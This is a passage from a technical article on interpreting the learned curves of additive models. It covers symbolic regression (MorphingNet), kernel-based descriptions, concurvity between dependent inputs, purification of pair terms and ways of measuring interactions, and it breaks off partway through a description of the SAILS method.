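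*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) instead describes a search for a formula whose gradient points in the same direction as the network's at every input, even if their lengths differ. This can identify a meaningful combination of inputs, such as a product, even if the network has stretched or squashed it. It doesn't help name a one-variable curve, because with one input the gradient can only point up or down. A square and a square root both rise between 0 and 1, so they would match perfectly.

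### MorphingNet

Symbolic regression is slow partly because it moves between formulas in jumps. Replacing an exponential with a sine gives a completely different function, which the program has to fit from scratch. Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, avoid these jumps with units that can change gradually from one family into another. One of their two kinds of unit computes

J(z) = (e^(qL) − 1)/q, where L = log(1 + βz)/β and q = α + iω

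Here i is the square root of −1, z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant, and α, ω and β are numbers that training adjusts. Different values give different families:

- With β and ω at zero, J is an exponential.
- With β and α at zero, its real and imaginary parts are a sine and a cosine, up to constants.
- With only β at zero, it is an oscillation that grows or dies away.
- With β away from zero and ω at zero, it is a power of 1 + βz.
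- As q approaches zero, it becomes a logarithm.

The other kind of unit is a ratio of polynomials. Training needs no library, and the trained network is already a formula, though usually a very long one. A second stage then tries to shorten it by replacing pieces with named functions from a library. It refits the constants after each replacement and keeps the change only if the formula gets shorter and the error stays within a fixed limit. Because the limit comes from the original formula, many small changes can't add up to a large loss of accuracy.

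To test this second stage, Gao and colleagues generated 48 datasets from formulas of four types. Each dataset had 5 to 50 inputs, most of them irrelevant in the larger datasets. They applied the second stage to 138 trained formulas. In the table, u, v and w are weighted sums of a few inputs.

| Type of formula | In the library? | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| (a + bu)/(1 + cv²) | Yes | 36 of 36 |
| e^(−a(u + 1))·sin(bv + c) | Yes | 29 of 34 |
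| sin u + vw | Yes | 31 of 34 |
| erf(u) + c·J0(v) | No | 0 of 34 |

For the three types within the library, the method recovered the generating formula in 96 of 104 cases. It reduced one result from 48 operations and 519 constants to one exponential times one sine, and removed the 45 irrelevant inputs. This task is harder than naming the curves of a GAM because it also requires finding the weighted sums and the products.

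The 104 cases are repeated fits to only three types of formula, with almost no noise in the data. On a separate benchmark of 130 problems, the version with ratios of polynomials reached an R² above 0.999 on 97% of problems when the data had no noise and on 70% at the highest noise level. R² measures accuracy, and an accurate formula is not necessarily the one that generated the data.

In five of the eight failures within the library, the recovered formula contained tanh where the true one had an exponential, with relative errors between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. Both functions were in the library, but the program stopped at tanh.

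### Describing a curve in words

Another approach describes a curve by broad properties, such as being periodic, instead of by an exact formula. It uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Each has a kernel, a formula for how strongly a function's values at any two inputs are correlated. The functions are smooth if the correlation fades gradually with distance, and periodic if it returns to its maximum at regular distances.

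Adding kernels corresponds to adding functions, so a sum of kernels that each use one input gives a GAM. In *Additive Gaussian Processes*, Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011) trained such a model on a sum of two sines, using data only from a small L-shaped region. The model recovered both curves and correctly predicted a peak far from the data. The kernels specified only that the curves were smooth, so the method could not identify the curves as sines.

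Compositional kernel search gives a curve the name of a function family. In *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search*, Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues (2013) start with four basic kernels, including smooth, periodic and linear ones. The program fits each one, keeps the best according to BIC, and tries every way of adding a kernel to it, multiplying it by one or swapping a part. It then repeats this with the new best kernel. To test the search, they generated 300 noisy points from each of several known kernels. With the least noise, it found all the relevant structure in all but one test. With more noise, it generally chose simpler structures, as one would want. It sometimes reported an extra linear trend, because a slowly varying smooth function can look almost straight.

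Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, turned the resulting kernels into English, as a first version of an "automatic statistician". The program expands the kernel into a sum of products and describes each product separately. One kernel in the product supplies the noun and the others modify it:

| Kernel | As a noun | As a modifier |
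|---|---|---|
| Smooth | smooth function | whose shape changes smoothly |
| Periodic | periodic function | modulated by a periodic function |
| Linear | linear function | with linearly varying amplitude |
| Changepoint | – | which applies until, or from, a date |

For example, the program describes a periodic kernel times a linear one as a "periodic function with linearly varying amplitude". For monthly numbers of airline passengers, it reported a linearly increasing function, which explained 85.4% of the variance. Adding a yearly cycle that grew over time brought the total to 98.5%, and adding a smooth function brought it to 99.8%. The rest was noise, which also grew over time. In records of the sun's brightness since 1610, the program found a cycle of 10.8 years and a flat period from 1643 to 1716. Astronomers know of both and call the flat period the Maunder minimum.

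Lloyd and colleagues compared these reports with formulas from Eureqa, a symbolic regression program. Eureqa described the yearly passenger cycle as a cosine, which approximated its shape poorly. "Periodic" was a better description because it made a weaker claim. Eureqa's formula for the solar data missed both the cycle and the flat period.

The drawback is that the program can name only a few kinds of function. A product of two linear kernels gives a quadratic, so the program could describe x2² in the running example precisely, but it could describe √x3 only as a smooth function. The sine in x1 completes only one cycle between 0 and 1, so the data would provide little evidence that it is periodic.

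### When the true function is not in the library

If the true function is missing from the library, most methods still return a plausible answer. The clearest case is the last row of the MorphingNet results, where the library lacked the error function erf and the Bessel function J0, both standard in physics. The program approximated them with formulas of 8 to 13 operations and relative errors below one millionth, so nobody could have told from the error alone that the formulas were wrong.

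Gao and colleagues cite two similar cases. The exact solution of an equation for friction in pipes requires the Lambert W function, and a symbolic search without it returned approximations made of logarithms. A neural network trained to write formulas was given values of a Bessel function and returned a simpler formula that the Bessel function approaches for large inputs. They also note that SRBench, the benchmark of 130 problems, gives every method the operators that the problems require. Scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how a method performs when nobody knows which functions to include.

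A simple curve can also get a low score because the library lacks its function. In Bagrow and Bongard's experiments, a KAN with a single curve learned the test formula √x almost perfectly for x between 0 and 4. Its symbolic fidelity was still 0% at the stricter threshold, even with three terms allowed, because the scoring library contained only x, x² and sine, and no sum of three such terms came close enough.

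It helps to keep a flexible curve as a fallback for functions missing from the library. When Bagrow and Bongard trained S2KANs on sin(x)/x without 1/x in the library, the spline learned 1/x almost exactly in three of five runs. They found this by fitting 1/x to the spline afterwards. A user who didn't think of 1/x would have had an unnamed curve, which is still a correct description of the network.

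A quick check is to fit the candidate family separately on each half of the range. If the family is right, the constants should agree. For the curve x², fitting a·eˣ + d gives a = 0.39 between 0 and 0.5 but a = 0.71 between 0.5 and 1, whereas fitting a square gives a = 1 on both halves. The check works even when the overall R² is high, and it doesn't require a rival candidate. Like any check over a limited range, it can miss a wrong family that matches the curve very closely there.

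### When to leave a curve unnamed

A library match is worth reporting if it reproduces the curve closely enough for the purpose, fits clearly better than the other candidates, and has stable constants. Otherwise the plotted curve is usually the better explanation, because a doubtful name adds only the risk that someone will rely on it outside the measured range.

Naming can also make the description less accurate. On eight noise-free problems, Gao and colleagues found that replacing the splines of trained KANs with library functions raised the median error from 0.0049 to 0.015. Even if the resulting formula is easier to read, it is less faithful as an explanation of the original network.

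Some curves have no short name because of what the model learned. For example, the pneumonia curves that Tan and colleagues distilled have steps because of how experts had divided up the measurements. A smooth S-shaped function might fit these curves with a respectable R², but it would hide the sudden changes at the boundaries, which a doctor would want to know about.

An analyst can name some curves and leave others unnamed. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* proposes formulas that can multiply and divide plotted curves as well as add them, so an unnamed curve can still be part of a formula. A curve can also be described in words, such as "rises throughout and gradually flattens". That description is true of a square root, a logarithm and many other functions, so it remains correct when the evidence can't distinguish between them. For the concrete data, it would also tell an engineer more than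 a formula with two trigonometric terms.

A numerical summary can also replace the name of a function family. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) applies symbolic search to pieces of trained neural networks, including one trained on galaxy rotation data. The search reproduced a known relation between the acceleration of matter in a galaxy and the gravity of its visible mass, and confirmed that the data don't single out one formula for it. The method therefore gives candidate formulas and also estimates the slope of the relation at each point, with a range of uncertainty. Astronomers can compare that slope with a theory's prediction without first agreeing on a function family.

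## When do several function families fit equally well?

Several function families can fit the same curve almost equally well, mainly when the data cover too narrow a range, one family is flexible enough to imitate another, noise hides the difference, or the inputs depend on each other. Dependent inputs cause the most trouble, because two GAMs can then give identical predictions for every row of a dataset and still have different curves.

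### A narrow range

Take the curve √x and fit a·log x + d to it, adjusting only a and d. The quality of the fit depends heavily on the range of x:

| Range of x | R² of the logarithm |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.998 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.979 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.935 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.889 |

Over a short interval, most smooth curves look like a straight line with a slight bend. Adjusting a and d matches the height and slope, so only the bend can distinguish the families. How well the data distinguish roots and logarithms depends on the ratio of the largest x to the smallest. Multiplying every x by 50 multiplies the root by a constant and adds a constant to the logarithm, and adjusting a and d compensates for both changes. Floor areas from 50 to 100 square metres are therefore no more informative than values from 1 to 2.

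The remedy is to test a wider range of inputs. A logarithm fitted to √x between x = 1 and x = 2 is about 0.60·log x + 0.99, which stays within about 0.013 of √x over that interval. At x = 9 it gives 2.3, while √x is 3, so a single query there would distinguish the two if the model still follows either function that far out. A gap of 0.013 would be enough only if the curve were exact, and a trained network just approximates the function it has learned, with errors that may well be larger than that.

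### Families that imitate others

A sine with a free frequency and phase can imitate a square as closely as one likes. Consider

2(1 − cos(bx))/b² = x² − b²x⁴/12 + …

The left side belongs to the sine family, since a cosine is a sine shifted by a quarter of a cycle. As b shrinks, every term on the right except x² vanishes. The table shows how well this function matches x² between 0 and 1, after adjusting its height and scale.

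| b | Share of a cycle covered | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% | over 0.9999999 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.9995 |
| π/2 | 25% | 0.997 |
| π | 50% | 0.924 |

More precise measurements don't solve this problem, because a sine with a smaller b can always fit within the remaining error. If the curve has small bumps of its own, the sine may fit slightly better than the square and be selected as the best match from the library.

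It helps to check how much of a cycle the data cover. A cycle has length 2π/b, which is about 63 when b = 0.1, so data between 0 and 1 can't show that the curve repeats. One full cycle seems a reasonable minimum for calling a curve a sine, and two would be much better. Large quantities that nearly cancel can also reveal that a sine is only imitating another function. At b = 0.1, the formula subtracts one quantity close to 200 from another to produce a curve of height 1.

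A flexible family can fit as well as a simpler function that it approaches as a limit. The exponential (e^(bx) − 1)/b approaches a straight line as b approaches 0, and a power with a free exponent can approach a logarithm, as in the Box–Cox transformation. When the flexible family fits well only near such a limit, the simpler function is the better description because it has fewer constants to adjust and is easier to refute.

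### Noise

Noise matters because the differences between families are so small. Between 1 and 2, the best-fitting logarithm typically differs from √x by 0.0053 (the root-mean-square gap). Suppose each observation has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an analyst picks whichever family leaves the smaller squared error. To be right about 98% of the time, the analyst needs roughly

n = (4σ/δ)²

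observations, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and δ is the typical gap between the families. This gives about 5,700 observations. Between 0 and 1 the gap is 0.079, and 26 observations are enough. Widening the range can thus save far more effort than collecting more data in the same place.

A model's outputs usually contain no noise, but averaging over random draws can introduce some. In the running example, f = sin(2πx1) + x2² + √x3, suppose we estimate the main effect of x2 by averaging over 300 fresh draws of x1 and x3 at each value of x2. Each average has a typical error of 0.04, about as large as the exponential's error in the middle of its fit to x2². Reusing the same 300 draws at every value of x2 removes the problem here because f is additive, so the error is the same everywhere and only shifts the curve up or down.

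Noise in the training data is harder to deal with because the model may have learned some of it. Repeating a query returns the same output, so any bump in the fitted curve remains. Retraining on fresh data can show whether the bump belongs to the relationship or to one particular sample.

### Concurvity

Suppose a dataset describes square plots of land, with the side as x1 and the area as x2, so that x2 = x1² in every row. If the outcome equals the area, then a GAM with a square in x1 and a GAM with a straight line in x2 make the same predictions. So does

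(1 − t)·x1² + t·x2

for any value of t. With t = 5, the curves are −4·x1² and 5·x2, two large effects that mostly cancel.

This is an extreme case of concurvity, in which functions of some inputs can approximate a function of another. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes the general case, where one can add any multiple of the shared function to one curve and subtract its approximation from the others with almost no effect on the predictions. Centring the curves doesn't prevent this.

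A GAM trained only on these rows can't determine t, because the prediction error is the same for every t, so the result depends on the fitting method. Backfitting that starts with x1 finds a square and leaves nothing for x2, while starting with x2 gives a straight line. A penalised spline that fits both curves together also gives the line, because a straight line has no bending penalty. For small neural networks, the result can depend on the random starting weights.

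If a separate model accepts any inputs, one can query it at points off the curve x2 = x1². The table compares three models at two points from the data and at the two points obtained by swapping their x2 values.

| Model | (0.5, 0.25), in data | (0.8, 0.64), in data | (0.8, 0.25), swapped | (0.5, 0.64), swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1² | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| x2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
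| x1·√x2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

All three models give the same outputs on the data but different outputs at each swapped point. These four points can also be used to test for additivity. If a model is additive, the sum of its outputs at the two original points minus the sum at the two swapped points is always zero. Conversely, a model must be additive if this difference is zero for every pair of points and every swapped input. Di Cecco (2026) uses this test in *The Quadrilateral Loss* to measure interactions in neural networks. Here the difference is 0 for the first two models and 0.09 for the third.

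No square plot has a side of 0.8 and an area of 0.25, so the answer describes only the model. Another network trained on the same rows might behave differently at those inputs. For predictions about real square plots, either description works.

### Nearly dependent inputs

Inputs are rarely exact functions of each other, and Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, work out how much a weaker dependence matters. They consider an outcome whose average is a sum of a function of X and a function of Z. If a fitted sum has mean squared error E, not counting noise in the outcome, then the mean squared error of each fitted function is at most

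E/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Z. The multiplier 1/(1 − ρ²) is 1.3 at ρ = 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. At ρ = 1, as with the square plots, there is no bound at all. These are worst cases, but they show why accurate predictions can come with badly wrong curves.

Different sets of curves can fit equally well even when the inputs are uncorrelated. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with two inputs, a normally distributed Z and its absolute value |Z|, where the outcome is also |Z|. The inputs have zero correlation, although Z determines |Z|. A neural additive model could have used only |Z|, but it learned curves for both inputs, and the outputs of those curves had a correlation of 0.92.

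Very flexible curves can cause a similar problem even when the inputs are independent. With few rows, a wiggly function of one input can by chance match a function of another at every training point. Pfeuffer and colleagues call this empirical concurvity and note that more data may fix it, though flexible models need a lot. For a surrogate, we can get more data by making more queries, but if the inputs are dependent, those queries have to include new combinations of input values.

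### What theory says about dependent inputs

If f = x1 + x2 and the inputs have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, each main effect has a slope of 1.5 because it includes part of the other input's effect. The main effects sum to 1.5·(x1 + x2), so a decomposition that starts with them has to add an "interaction" of −0.5·(x1 + x2), even though f is additive.

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If the inputs are correlated, the functions this decomposition can express without interactions are a strict subset of GAMs. A test based on these averages may therefore report interactions in an exactly additive model.

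They also work out the case f = x1 + x1·x2 for normally distributed inputs. The table gives the curves for a correlation of 0.5, leaving out constants.

| Method | Curve for x1 | Curve for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects, independent inputs | x1 | 0 |
| Main effects, correlated inputs | x1 + 0.5·x1² | 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x2² |
| Closest GAM, correlated inputs | x1 + 0.4·x1² | 0.4·x2² |

The squares come from the product combined with the correlation between the inputs, although the formula itself contains no squares. Someone who calls the curve for x2 a square is therefore partly describing how the inputs vary together.

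Ferrere and colleagues study a different decomposition, which requires every interaction to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its inputs. Under this rule, x1 + x2 has no interaction and keeps its slopes of 1. They prove that the decomposition is unique and stable for continuous inputs in a bounded box, provided that the probability density is bounded above and never falls below some positive value, so every combination of values in the box must have a reasonable chance of occurring. The square plots violate this condition, as does any dataset with impossible combinations.

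Ferrere and colleagues' proof gives explicit building blocks, polynomials divided by the density of the inputs they involve, so one can estimate the curves by least squares from a model's outputs. In a test with known main effects, the competing methods, including Shapley values and two kinds of GAM, all followed the true curves closely and attributed almost no effect to an unused third input. But the density in that test only allows correlations below 1/3 between inputs, which is too weak for a serious test of concurvity. They also do not establish how quickly the estimated curves approach the true ones.

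### Equally accurate GAMs with different curves

These ambiguities occur in real data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared nine ways of training GAMs on ten classification datasets, including medical, financial and criminal-justice data. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUCs of the four best-known flexible methods were within about 0.2 percentage points of each other on average, but their curves sometimes implied contradictory basic facts.

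On the COMPAS dataset, which records reoffending among defendants in Florida, splines showed a strong effect of race, but a version of boosted trees that always picks the most useful input next showed almost none. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 74.3% and 74.5%. Splines also showed risk rising strongly with length of stay, while the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), which favours flat stretches, showed no effect and had an AUC of 74.2%. Chang and colleagues warn that a method that uses few inputs can hide an effect of race by moving it to correlated inputs.

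In the MIMIC-II intensive-care data, trees and FLAM found a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332 on a blood-oxygen measure. That value was the average, which someone had filled in for missing measurements, mostly those of healthier patients. Splines smoothed over the drop and distorted the curve from 300 to 600. An analyst looking for a function family would have matched one to this smooth curve, though part of its shape came from how the dataset handled missing values.

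Chang and colleagues tested which methods recover known curves by keeping the inputs of six real datasets and generating new outcomes from five kinds of GAM they had already trained. The last column below gives each method's worst score across the five generating GAMs, averaged over the datasets. On each test, the best method scores 100 and the worst scores 0.

| Method | Average AUC on real data | Worst-case recovery of curves |
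|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 86.6% | 38.1 |
| Boosted one-split trees (XGBoost) | 86.6% | 52.2 |
| Splines | 86.5% | 35.1 |
| FLAM | 86.4% | 53.8 |
| Boosting, most useful input first | 86.2% | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 85.3% | 20.3 |

Methods tended to do best on data generated by their own kind of GAM. Splines recovered smooth curves well but did poorly on jumps. Trees did poorly on smooth curves, learning abrupt changes in the effect of blood pressure near 175 and 225 even when the true curve was smooth. This weakens Chang and colleagues' explanation for similar jumps in the real data, which they attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. The explanation is plausible, but the trees alone can't establish it.

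They recommend tree-based GAMs overall. For naming functions, it seems better to fit both splines and trees and to trust the features they share.

Later work suggests that the choice of inputs can be as important as the choice of method. Zhang and colleagues generated data from

Y = 2·X1² + X5³ + 2·sin(X6) + noise

where X5 was X3² plus a little noise. A neural additive model given X1, X5 and X6 had a root-mean-square error of 0.528. Replacing X5 with X3 raised it only to 0.539, with standard deviations of about 0.01 across five runs. The noise in Y alone had a standard deviation of 0.5, so it hid most of the difference. One model's formula would have a cube and the other's a sixth power.

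More encouragingly, Di Cecco found that three quite different ways of training additive neural networks on the California Housing data reached similar errors, and that the methods that converged also agreed on the curves. But when Siems and colleagues used the same dataset to train 60 neural additive models that differed only in their starting weights, the importance of correlated inputs varied considerably between models. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, so it's hard to know why their results differ. Incomplete training is one possibility, since backfitting also converges very slowly when inputs are strongly correlated.

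### Do penalties on concurvity help?

Siems and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the average absolute correlation between pairs of curves. In their experiment with Z and |Z|, the penalty reduced the correlation between the two curves from 0.92 to −0.03. On California Housing, the curves for population and number of households had largely cancelled each other, and with the penalty both became nearly flat. Importance scores also varied less between runs, but test error rose from about 0.58 to 0.64.

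Stable curves can still be wrong. When two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model use an arbitrary one and ignore the other. In the California Housing dataset, the importance scores of correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude formed two clusters, which is consistent with the same kind of selection.

The penalty can also rule out a correct answer. In the example of y = x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.5, if the curves are straight lines, any two with non-zero slopes are correlated, so the model can avoid the penalty only by dropping one input. The other input then gets a slope of 1.5, and R² falls from 1 to 0.75. Pfeuffer and colleagues show more generally that removing the correlation changes what a model estimates, from the full effect of an input to the part that the other inputs cannot predict.

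Zhang and colleagues also object that the penalty can leave the curves dependent on each other in nonlinear ways. When they trained models on min(x1, x2) − 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2, with inputs correlated at 0.9, stronger penalties made the curves less correlated but did not remove this dependence. They suggest penalising every kind of dependence, but no pair of curves could express the interaction in this function, whatever the penalty.

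A penalty may be worthwhile for a GAM that makes predictions and needs to look similar each time someone retrains it, but the resulting fit is weak evidence of which function family is correct. If the aim is to explain another model, choosing queries that vary the inputs separately directly addresses the cause of the ambiguity.

### Checks on a proposed name

Repeating the fit with new queries and different random starts shows how often the same family fits best. If the square root fits best in 11 of 20 refits, the evidence doesn't support naming it as the form. Refitting a surrogate to one model tests the description of that model, but a claim about the world also requires retraining the model on new samples. Enouen and Liu trained five GAMs on hospital data, with accuracies between 90.6% and 91.5%, and the spread between the models' curves showed which effects were uncertain. Training with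 some inputs hidden at random made the curves agree more closely at about the same accuracy. Part of that agreement may come from the method's rule for dividing shared effects, so it doesn't prove that the curves are right.

Another approach is to search directly for alternatives that fit well. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) shows 100 sets of curves for MIMIC-II, sampled from GAMs whose loss is within about 1% of the best. Many of the sets follow the same pattern, but some differ. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving such a collection to experts in the field, who may know which inputs can plausibly have an effect.

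**Other algorithms.** A name should survive a change from splines to trees, allowing for the steps. If only one of them shows a jump or a flat stretch, the analyst should query the model more densely there. (Changing the link function can change the name as well.)

The next check is to query the model beyond the original interval and refit the constants. If the frequency of a fitted sine keeps shrinking as the range grows, the sine is probably approximating a simpler function. If the model behaves differently outside the interval, the original function family may still be correct inside it.

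The most efficient check is to fit every remaining candidate, compute their predictions over all permitted inputs, and query the model where they disagree most. For a curve that looks like x² between 0 and 1, the square gives 9 at x = 3, the fitted exponential from the previous section gives 11.4, and a fitted sine with b = 1 gives 4.3, so one query there can rule out at least two of the three. A sine with b = 0.1 gives 8.93 at x = 3, which is too close to the square to separate them, but at x = 30 it gives about 400 instead of 900. For dependent inputs, querying the swapped points separates the candidates in the same way.

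When the GAM is itself the predictor, querying it can't show which function family is correct, because the queries only reproduce the curves it already has. If those curves are meant to describe the world, the analyst needs data in which the inputs vary separately. For the plots of land, that means measuring some that aren't square.

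## What happens when factors interact?

When factors interact, a GAM's curve for a factor shows only an average of its effects. The shape of that average depends on the range of the other inputs and on the link function, so the same model can give curves with different functional forms. Terms for pairs of inputs can represent many interactions exactly, and richer classes of model can represent more, but both are harder to read than separate curves.

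### One product, several names

Take f = x1·x2, where the inputs are independent and both uniform over the same range. Fixing x1 and averaging over x2 gives x1 times the mean of x2, so the main effect of x1 is a straight line whose slope is that mean. If each input has mean μ and variance σ², the main effects account for this share of the variance of f:

2μ² / (2μ² + σ²)

| Range of both inputs | Main effect of x1 | Share of variance |
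|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | Flat | 0 |
| −0.5 to 1 | Rising line, slope 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 1 | Rising line, slope 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 1 to 2 | Rising line, slope 1.5 | 0.98 |
| −1 to 0 | Falling line, slope −0.5 | 0.86 |

The formula is the same in every row. When the inputs range from −1 to 1, the closest sum of one-variable functions is the constant 0, so a GAM would show that the output depends on neither input. When they range from 0 to 1, the GAM fits two rising lines and reaches the R² of 6/7 found earlier.

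Changing the link changes the names again. If both inputs are positive, a GAM with a logarithmic link represents the product exactly, as it did for body-mass index, using two logarithmic curves. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, studied the change from one case to the other by modelling

(1 − λ)·log(x1·x2) + λ·x1·x2

for inputs between 0 and 1. The main effects were logarithms at λ = 0 and straight lines at λ = 1. For values in between, the main effect of x1 is (1 − λ)·log x1 + λ·x1/2 plus a constant, so neither name is right. The interaction kept the same pattern throughout and grew with λ.

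The correct curve for x1 in the same product can therefore be a flat line, a rising line, a falling line or a logarithm, depending on the input ranges and the link. For a model with interactions, a name like "linear" means little unless the explanation also gives both.

A logarithmic link requires positive outputs, and it introduces an interaction into the additive function x1 + x2. No smooth link makes x1·x2 + x3 additive, because only a linear link can keep x1 and x3 from interacting, and x1 and x2 still interact under a linear link.

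### Pairwise terms and purification

The usual remedy is to add a function for each pair of inputs that interact:

g(E[y]) = β + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fjk(xj, xk)

Such a model is called a GA²M, and people usually plot its pair terms as heatmaps. One pair term can represent x1·x2 exactly over any range. But ten inputs have 45 possible pairs and a hundred have 4,950, so someone has to choose which to include.

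The standard method, FAST, adds the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead fitted TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, and selected the interactions that mattered most often in its predictions. On 35 regression datasets, GAMs with these interactions had an average rank of 3.52 among nine methods, compared with 4.64 for FAST. The choice of interactions still depended on the sample. When they used 400 samples instead of 500 to choose eight interactions, their method kept 75% of its original choices and FAST kept 60%.

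Pair terms also make the curves ambiguous because, as with x1 + x1·x2 earlier, there are many ways to split the output between main effects and interactions. Purification settles this by moving everything that a single variable can express out of the pair terms. For a pair term stored as a table, Lengerich and colleagues use these steps:

1. For each value of x1, average the term over x2. Subtract this average from the term and add it to the curve for x1.
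2. Do the same for each value of x2.
3. Repeat until all the averages are zero, then centre the curves and move their averages into β.

The table applies this to x1·x2 with two equally likely values per input.

| x1 | x2 | Pair term | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | −0.1875 | −0.0625 |
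| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

The last column is (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2), the interaction from the first section. Each centred curve is a line with slope 0.5, running from −0.125 to 0.125, and the model's outputs haven't changed.

One pass is enough here because all the combinations are equally likely. Otherwise the averages have to be weighted by how common each combination is, as the *purify* function does in InterpretML, the software package for explainable boosting machines. Lengerich and colleagues proved that the amount left to move then at least halves with each iteration.

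Purification can change what a reader concludes from a model. On the COMPAS data, many of the main effects in a boosted-tree model with pair terms had the opposite sign to those in ordinary GAMs, and purification brought them much closer together. On California Housing, the unpurified heatmap for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. This error came from the separate effects of the latitudes and longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and it disappeared after purification.

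An analyst should therefore purify a model before matching its curves to a library. The result still depends on the weights, and Lengerich and colleagues found that different estimates of the data distribution gave main effects that differed noticeably in strength. Purified curves can also be rougher than the originals, because they take on noise that was previously in the pair terms.

Even a purified heatmap is harder to read than a curve. *BAM* (2026) tries to make pair terms easier to interpret by restricting each one to an ellipse, whose geometry readers can read off its parameters, but this limits the interactions the terms can represent.

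### Measuring the departure from additivity

With independent inputs, the simplest measure of interaction is the share of variance that the closest sum of one-variable functions leaves unexplained, but it doesn't show which inputs interact. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) measures individual pairs using the partial-dependence surface, which is the model's average output on the link scale for each combination of two inputs. If the surface is not a sum of two one-variable functions, the pair interacts. This can miss interactions among three inputs. For example, if the model is x1·x2·x3 and the inputs are independent and average zero, the surface for every pair is flat.

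Another option is the mixed derivative, the rate at which the effect of x1 changes with x2. It is zero for an additive function and 1 for x1·x2. But many neural networks compute piecewise linear functions, whose mixed derivatives are zero on every piece. All their interactions come from the kinks between the pieces, where the derivative doesn't exist.

Di Cecco's quadrilateral loss avoids this by comparing points that are some distance apart. It uses the four-point difference from the previous section, written Qi when two points x and x̃ swap their values of input i. For the function x1·x2, Qi is (x1 − x̃1)(x2 − x̃2). If the inputs are independent, the average of Qi² is four times the variance of all interactions involving xi. Each estimate takes four queries per pair of points, and the loss also works for piecewise linear networks.

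Di Cecco added a penalty, the average of Qi² times a constant λ, to the training objective of a network for California Housing. With λ = 0.1, the interaction measure fell by 91%, while the test error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Most of the original network's interactions were therefore unnecessary for accuracy, although removing almost all of the interaction raised the error to 0.470. Training with the penalty produces a different network, so its curves don't explain the original one.

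The experiment also shows when a slice of the model can be read as an input's curve. Di Cecco made these slices by plotting the output against each input with the others fixed at their averages. The slices for median income and house age looked about the same at every λ. Those for latitude and longitude were irregular without the penalty and settled only at λ of about 10 or more. If inputs interact, fixing the others at different values gives a different slice, so treating any one slice as the input's curve would be arbitrary.

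Large interactions weren't always important. Latitude and longitude had the largest interactions before the penalty took effect, and it shrank them by more than 99.9%. Average occupancy had the smallest, but the penalty reduced those only sixfold. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between the size of an input's interactions before and after the penalty averaged just 0.25. Choosing pair terms by the size of their interactions in an unrestricted network may therefore work poorly.

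### How much interaction do fitted models contain?

Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, provide some evidence from real data. Their model, MJBoost, is a sum of units of the form

h(φ1(x1) + … + φd(xd))

Each unit applies one more learned curve to the output of a GAM, so it works like a GAM whose link function is also learned. A sum of units can represent interactions of any order. Because each input enters a unit through a single curve, the main effects and pair terms can also be computed almost exactly, without random sampling.

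When the model was fitted to 35 standard regression tasks, the main effects accounted for a median of 95% of the variance of the predictions, the pair terms for 5.7% and everything else for 0.8%. A GAM would therefore describe most of these fitted models fairly well, and a GA²M very well.

Terms that explain a small share of the variance can still matter for accuracy. Dropping the interactions among three or more inputs raised the test error by a median of 4.1%, but by more than a factor of ten on two tasks, one involving video-game frame rates and the other video transcoding. For aircraft-wing noise, the main and pair terms explained 84% of the variance of the predictions, yet using only those terms raised the test error from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels.

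Some interactions are easy to explain in words. In the model of house prices around Seattle, increasing the above-ground area from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet added $300,000 to the predicted price at a northern latitude and $268,000 further south. The main-effect curve for area would be a reasonable summary at both latitudes.

### SAILS: describing the form of an interaction

A heatmap shows an interaction without naming its form. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, describe the form with one-variable curves. The user chooses a factor of interest, here x1, and the method proceeds as follows:

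1. Divide the range of x1 into short intervals.
2. For each case, find how much the output changes across its interval when the other inputs stay fixed, and divide by the width of the interval. This is the local effect, which ALE would average.
3. In each interval, fit a GAM that predicts the local effects from the other inputs.

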